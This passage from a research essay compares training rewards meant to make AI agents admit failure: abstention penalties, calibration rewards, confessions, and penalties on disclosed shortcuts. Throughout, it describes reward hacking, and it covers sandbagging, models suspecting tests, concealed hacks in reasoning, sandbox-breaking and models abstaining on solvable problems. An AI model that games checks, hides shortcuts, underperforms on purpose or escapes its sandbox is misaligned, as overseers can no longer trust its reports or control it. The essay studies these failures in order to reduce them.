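| Impossible coding problems, prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer-use tasks, prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 throughout, most clearly when the prompt told it not to hack. On the coding problems, that instruction lowered Opus 4.6's hacking rate by 7.5 percentage points and Mythos Preview's by 17.5. Mythos Preview seems more responsive to the instruction but only somewhat less inclined to hack without it, and it still hacked one in five of the impossible problems when told not to.

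These rates count workarounds, so they don't show how often the models concealed them. In separate tests of coding conduct, Mythos Preview scored 10 for honesty, the maximum, in one condition. That is compatible with a high hack rate, because a model can use a workaround and disclose it. Comparing Anthropic's 37.5% with OpenAI's 17% for GPT-5 therefore doesn't show that Claude was less honest.

The later Claude results use another measure, the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In tests where Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in November 2026 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%. The large fall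 since Mythos 5 shows that Anthropic can reduce this kind of workaround, but the figures don't measure whether the newer models report failure more honestly.

OpenAI tested its own models and several Claude models on its benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Claude Fable 5 caused unintended outcomes in 18.3% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 11.5%. For OpenAI's models, the rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for Astra. Newer models did better at both companies, but OpenAI is a competitor of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and it ran the test without the extra protections that normally accompany the products. The benchmark also counts outcomes such as unauthorised purchases, which are not false reports.

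### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Tests with impossible tasks, which are the most relevant to admitting failure, may be especially easy to recognise because such tasks are unusual. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored noticeably more on some evaluations than in simulated ordinary work, and OpenAI singles out those with impossible coding tasks. In the ExploitGym test, much of Astra's reasoning of this kind was about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

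In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Astra expressed such suspicions in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of these suspicions and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. That conclusion also applies to the 17 false labels in 10,000 attempts.

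*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published tests whether or not it was pretending to be aligned. Another LessWrong essay, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects that OpenAI treats some of the model's better behaviour as good news when it might be a warning sign. These objections show why a low rate of misbehaviour in a test the model can recognise as a test needs support from other evidence, though they don't establish that Astra was pretending.

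OpenAI checked whether Astra's improvement could be explained by suspicion that it was being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated internal coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned one, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This makes it less likely that suspicion stated in its reasoning explains the improvement, but it can't rule out suspicion that Astra didn't write down.

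According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning also contains less that would incriminate it. This weakens the evidence from the deployment simulation, where OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but revealed it less, the monitor would detect less misbehaviour even though behaviour hadn't improved. Some serious actions, such as deleting someone's files, are obvious without the reasoning, but a false claim to have checked a result is much harder to spot from actions alone. This problem therefore probably affects the figures for dishonest reports more than those for destructive actions.

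In earlier tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, treated the problem as temporary, or planned to be open about it. Its final response might then present unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss this dishonesty. Intent is also hard to judge, because a model that plans to disclose a failure and then doesn't may have decided against it or lost track of the plan while writing.

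### The comparison that would settle it

The laboratories' reports suggest that reward can probably change how often large models admit failure. GPT-5 improved most where OpenAI had rewarded admissions, and a faulty reward apparently taught GPT-5.1 to fake searches. The reports give much weaker evidence that ordinary outcome rewards made the earlier models reluctant to admit failure. To show that, a laboratory would have to train copies of one large model, changing only the reward.

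An experiment could start from a single checkpoint and train every copy on the same mixture of feasible and infeasible tasks. Some copies would earn a reward only when a checker that ignores the closing message accepts the result. A model that reads the message and can be fooled by it would grade others. A third group would use the checker but also earn a reward for accurately admitting failure. Comparing the first two groups would help separate the incentive explanation from the grader explanation. The third would show whether rewarding admissions is enough to prevent reluctance to admit failure, and how much it reduces task success.

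One run of each kind wouldn't be enough. Admission rates across Feng and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of 0.185. If large models varied as much, researchers would need about six runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 on blocked coding tasks. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take more than fifty of each. Branching the copies from a late checkpoint would reduce the compute each run needs but leave less time for the rewards to have an effect.

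Outside researchers should write the tests after training. They should mix solvable tasks with impossible ones, so that a model gains nothing by declaring everything impossible. They should count honest reports only among failed attempts, and check the models' claims against files and tool records without relying on the models' reasoning. Building the tasks from ordinary work, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations, would give the models less reason to suspect a test.

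## Which training signals make agents report failure

OpenAI could reward GPT-5 for admitting failure because it had deliberately made the tasks impossible. On an ordinary task, developers don't know in advance whether an attempt will fail, and if they reward admissions too generously, the agent may give up on work it could have done. Many researchers have instead penalized wrong answers, so that "I don't know" becomes the better choice when the model is unsure. Others have the model state its confidence, or ask it afterwards for an honest account of what it did. Most of the results come from models answering questions, so we can only partly predict how these signals would work on a coding agent.

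### Charging for wrong answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earns more reward on average than saying "I don't know" only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

If a group has two attempts, one that abstains and one that gives a wrong answer, a pass-or-fail reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward scores the abstention above the group's average and the wrong answer below it.

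The same reward can also discourage abstention. Suppose three of eight attempts abstain. If the other five are wrong, the average reward is −0.625, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.625 before GRPO's scaling. If four of the five are right, the average is +0.375 and each abstention has an advantage of −0.375. In Wei and colleagues' training runs, abstention became more common in groups without a correct answer and less common in groups with at least one.

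They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied it with retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two trained models differ only in the reward, so comparing them tests the incentive explanation better than most before-and-after comparisons do, at least for quizzes. The pass-or-fail reward almost eliminated abstention, while the three-way reward tripled it. The rate of correct answers was about 4 points lower with the three-way reward than with the pass-or-fail reward, and the rate of wrong answers was 20 points lower.

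Training with the three-way reward loses more correct answers when the model knows little. On MuSiQue, a set of harder questions, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model without retrieved documents got 13.2% right and 84.8% wrong after pass-or-fail training. With the three-way reward, it got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. This is close to the behavior the reward favors, since the model was likely to be wrong on most of these questions, but it also lost nearly three quarters of the correct answers.

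### Choosing the penalty

A penalty of 1 makes sense if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. Reinforced Hesitation, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), lets developers set the penalty, $\lambda$. With a penalty of 10, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above about 91%.

Researchers trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. The runs differed only in the penalty, apart from small adjustments to the run without one.

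| Penalty | Wrong answers | Abstention on easy puzzles | Abstention on hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | Under 1% | About 10% after a temporary peak of 97% | Over 95% |
| 20 | None, because it never answers | 100% | 100% |

Having a penalty mattered more than its size within the range of 1 to 5. The models also abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, so they had learned something about their chances of success.

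The separation was less sharp on competition mathematics, where Mohamadi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. The model lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

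Telling a model about the penalty after training worked much less well. When Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of their answers wrong. They conclude that prompts can't override this training, which is probably too strong, since the models Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stakes rose, though still too little.

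Training a separate model for every level of risk is expensive. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with the penalty stated in the prompt, but it responded only weakly to changes in the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. If six of eight attempts abstain and two are wrong, each abstention gets an advantage of +0.58 and each error gets −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

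He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. Their model's user states how accurate its answers should be. When they raised this target from 10% to 90%, a four-billion-parameter model abstained on about 49% of questions, up from about 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. This suggests that a single model can learn to adjust to different targets, although this one still fell short of the 90% target on average.

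### When a model stops answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can produce a model that abstains on every puzzle, including the easy ones, and why more training may not repair it.

Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a question, and $q$ the chance that its answer is right. Answering then earns $m = q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average, and abstaining earns 0, so the average reward for the question is $Pm$. Training adjusts an internal score, $v$, that determines $P$. The average reward changes with this score at the rate

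$$\frac{d(Pm)}{dv} = P(1-P)\,m$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Once a model has nearly stopped answering, training therefore barely changes how often it answers, even on questions where answering would earn a high reward.

This can do harm mainly because the model uses the same parameters for every question. If it learned about each question separately, it would abstain only on those it was likely to get wrong. Suppose the penalty is 4, and the model has a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Answering an easy question scores 0.75 on average, and answering a hard one scores −2.5. The hard questions push the model towards abstaining more strongly than the easy ones push it towards answering, so it may begin to abstain on both.

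The training curve can hide the problem because the average reward rises from −0.875 when the model answers everything to 0 when it answers nothing. To see that anything had gone wrong, the developers would have to know that answering only the easy questions earns 0.375.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the reference anchoring that Feng and colleagues used, may not prevent this. Che and colleagues show that the usual form of this penalty contains the same factor, $P(1-P)$, so its pull weakens along with the reward's. Measuring the drift in the opposite direction would keep its pull strong, but developers don't normally do that.

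GRPO's grouping makes recovery even harder. If the model answers 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no answer and so provide no training signal. When a group contains one answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of success is above 50%, although with a penalty of 4 the model should answer only when that chance is at least 80%.

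Che and colleagues also observed the collapse in real models. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve, and both the reward's push and the drift penalty's pull then measured zero. A single run at seven billion parameters eventually recovered, which the theory allows but predicts will happen very late. Much of the argument relies on these experiments because the proofs concern simplified models and don't fully cover an ordinary language model. Other groups' results also fit. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 and recovered by step 300, while one trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

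### Losing practice on hard problems

Even a model that still answers easy questions may stop improving on hard ones. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time. In about a third of groups of eight attempts, at least one succeeds, and a pass-or-fail reward makes whatever led to that success more likely. If a wrong answer instead carries a penalty of 1, abstaining has a higher expected reward than trying. Once the model has learned to abstain, it produces no successes to learn from, so it never gets good enough for trying to become the better choice.

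Che and colleagues make the same point mathematically. The signal that improves the model's answers is proportional to how often it answers, so as the model answers less, it loses the signal for producing better answers, which could have made answering worthwhile again. Bottman and Oblomkov address a similar problem by rewarding checked honest answers generously at first and cutting the reward only after the model has had time to build skill.

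An agent may avoid this problem because it can try first and admit failure afterwards. Developers could give the password agent 1 for success, 0 for a failure it admits and −1 for a failure it reports as success. An agent that reports honestly would then never lose reward by trying. The collapse that Che and colleagues describe happens only if answering everything loses reward on average. But an agent that usually claimed success after failing would still lose reward by trying, and it might learn to give up before it learned to report honestly. The grader would also have to read the agent's closing message to tell whether it admitted failure or claimed success. None of these studies tested such a reward on agents.

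### Scoring the model's stated confidence

As a remedy, Che and colleagues have the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and turns answers below it into abstentions. Because the model always states a confidence, the part of the reward that depends on it always applies. In their experiments, this improved both accuracy and calibration while raising the share of questions answered.

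The best-known reward of this kind is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.3, it earns $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$ when it is right and $-0.09$ when it is wrong, which averages

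$$0.3 \times 0.51 - 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.09$$

If it states 0.9, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, which averages

$$0.3 \times 0.99 - 0.7 \times 0.81 = -0.27$$

For a given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability, $p$, that the answer is correct. That average reward is $p^2$, so the model still gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

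The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
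|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The stated confidence of the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward seems to have been near 100% on almost every question. The model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is the error that constant 100% confidence would produce. Its error rate and calibration error also match on the other datasets. RLCR removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point, and on mathematics problems it cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error was still 0.21, so stated confidence is less reliable when the questions differ from those in training.

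Developers can get some of the benefit without changing the reward. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were right, and its predictions had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. But this approach requires running two large models, and it doesn't change what the first model tells the user.

When a coding agent's test has visibly failed, its stated confidence should be close to 0. Under RLCR's formula, stating 0 gives a reward of 0 and stating 0.9 gives a reward of -0.81. RLCR therefore rewards admitting failure more than falsely claiming success, while the ordinary outcome reward treats them the same. But it trains the agent to predict the checker's verdict. If the agent replaces the database with a stand-in and the checker accepts it, the agent gets the full reward by stating a confidence of 1, even though it hasn't done what the user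 asked.

### Deliberately wrong answers

A model might also game a confidence reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0, which would then be perfectly accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

RLCR's own formula resists it. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and an honest attempt earns $p^2$, which is always at least 0. But suppose the developers care more about calibration and multiply the confidence term by $k$. An honest attempt is then worth

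$$p - kp(1-p)$$

With $k = 2$ and a 30% chance of success, the expected reward is −0.12, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. The same is true whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Dropping the reward for correctness, or replacing the squared gap with a logarithmic score, can create the same incentive.

Damani and colleagues had tried rewards with this weakness and saw no clear gaming when they trained for correctness and calibration together. Tan and colleagues found that models did game the weak rewards on some questions in practical datasets, while the rewards classed as safe under their theory were resistant to gaming. If the grader counts an abstention as a wrong answer, a model can also game a weak reward by abstaining with low confidence on questions it could have tried, which would look like modesty to a user.

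Researchers disagree about whether to train models to abstain directly or to train them to state their confidence and set a threshold afterwards. Mohamadi et al. found that their directly trained models scored higher than an RLCR-style model whenever errors were penalised. He et al. found the two approaches about equally well calibrated at four billion parameters, with direct training ahead at thirty billion. Che et al. favour stated confidence because it avoids collapse. These results are compatible if direct training works better when the penalty is moderate but risks a collapse that training stated confidence avoids.

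### A separate report that earns its own reward

OpenAI has tried leaving the task reward unchanged and rewarding honesty separately. After the model answers, OpenAI asks it for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether the answer achieved each objective, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*).

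The model keeps its task reward whatever it confesses. If it lost that reward for confessing truthfully, training would teach it to hide what it had done. Barak and colleagues compare letting the model keep its reward to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of their crime.

A coding task illustrates the incentives. If an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, hacking earns more reward. Suppose the judge of the model's confession is just as easy to fool, so that a confession that falsely denies the hack also succeeds half of the time. The model still does better by admitting the hack, provided the judge accepts a true confession more than half of the time.

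Suppose a hack has already earned the agent a reward of 1, and the judge accepts 80% of true confessions, giving 1 more for each. Confessing truthfully then brings the average total to 1.8, while lying brings it to 1.5. If a true confession forfeited the task reward, its average total would be only 0.8, and lying would earn more reward.

The argument assumes that it is easier to verify a true confession than to pass off a false one. Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. A model that cheated on purpose can identify what it did and point to the evidence, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than search a whole answer for faults. The agent that replaced the database, for instance, could name the file that contains the stand-in.

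One experiment tested this idea by training a model with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whether or not it did. As training went on, the judge caught fewer violations in the answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one case, the model wrote a letter from a chef with false word counts after its sentences, then reported in its confession that it had not met the required word counts.

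This supports the argument, but a word count is unusually easy to check once someone points to the sentence. Advani's judges favoured failed agents that sounded confident, even when the judges could see a record of the agents' actions. If a confession judge has the same bias, and the misbehaviour takes hours to verify, a confident denial may succeed more often than it did here.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training on tests unlike the training tasks. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to state that the misbehaviour had caused it to miss an objective. The untrained model often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often admitted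 to submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but a developer would want to know why the model submitted wrong answers at least as much as that it had done so.

### What a confession can miss

Confessions are less reliable when the model is confused than when it misbehaves on purpose. An agent can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed, like that of the agent in Kaynar and colleagues' tests that added up only half of the sales data.

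The fixed format also limits what a confession covers. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may honestly answer every question the developers ask and still not mention a problem they didn't think to ask about. The model's written reasoning might reveal it. When the researchers gave a monitor the confession instead of the reasoning, the monitor often did worse, though the confession helped on some tests. They see confessions and written reasoning as complementary, partly because confessions still work with models that write out no reasoning.

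A confession also comes too late to prevent the hacking. The agent is still rewarded for hacking the tests, so it has as much reason as before to use a workaround. It may also still tell the user that the tests pass and admit the truth only in the confession. The user is then no better informed unless the product shows them the confession or the developers act on it.

Unlike the other honesty rewards, confessions don't require the judge to have the right answer, so developers can add them to all of their training environments, including those without a reliable checker. Barak and colleagues hope this will let honesty training grow along with the rest of reinforcement learning.

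The honesty is less certain to last outside training. A reward-seeking model, like the late o3 checkpoint in the promise test, might confess accurately because it expects a judge to read the confession, and might stop if it believed nobody would read it.

### When disclosure costs the model reward

Google accidentally trained a model in a way that took away reward for revealing what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong.

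During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. Anyone who measured cheating by those words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

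The password task shows how such a penalty can make an agent hack more often and disclose it less often. Suppose the agent makes a group of eight attempts. It admits failure in four, and in the other four it uses a stand-in database that the checker accepts. In two of those last four, it mentions the stand-in and loses 0.5 points for doing so.

| Attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage before scaling |
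|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the stand-in and mentions it | 2 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Uses the stand-in silently | 2 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Admits failure | 4 | 0 | −0.375 |

Training reinforces every use of the stand-in, but it reinforces undisclosed uses five times as strongly as disclosed ones. Doubling the penalty to 1 would make disclosed uses rarer by lowering their advantage to −0.25, but it would also raise the advantage of undisclosed uses to +0.75. The penalty can discourage both kinds of use only if the grader can detect the stand-in when the model doesn't disclose it.

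The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. But Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

Dragan and Popa present this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes a framework for working out when developers can optimize written reasoning without making it much harder to monitor.

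The Google run concerned shortcuts in reasoning, but scoring affects closing messages in the same way. A grader that lowers the score when a model's summary admits that a test never ran penalizes disclosure, even if the developers meant only to reward finished work. Developers could avoid this by basing penalties on what the grader finds in files and tool records, and by making sure that an accurate admission never lowers the score.

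### How the signals compare

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward for admitting failure on infeasible tasks, and this signal has the clearest published results on agents with tools. Both this reward and mixing unanswerable problems into mathematics training work only where developers know that a task is impossible. The signals in the table also apply to ordinary tasks, but researchers have tested them much less on agents.

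| Signal | What earns reward | What the grader must check | How it fails | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors, with 0 for abstaining (Wei and colleagues; Mohamadi and colleagues) | Right answers, and declining when an error is likely | The right answer, and whether the model abstained | The model stops trying hard problems, or stops answering altogether | Questions, puzzles and mathematics |
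| Stated confidence (Damani and colleagues) | Right answers, and confidence that matches the chance of being right | The right answer | The model is confident in a workaround the checker accepts; with a badly weighted reward, it answers wrongly on purpose | Questions and mathematics |
| Confession (Barak and colleagues) | An honest account of the answer, in addition to the task reward | Whether the account matches what the model did | The account misses honest mistakes and unasked questions, and the original misbehaviour still pays | Writing tasks and tests of misbehaviour, including reward hacking and scheming; no separate results for long agent tasks |
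| Penalty for disclosed shortcuts (Google) | Work whose written reasoning doesn't reveal a shortcut | Only what the model writes | The model hides its shortcuts and may take more of them | One small training run, which Google did not intend as a test |
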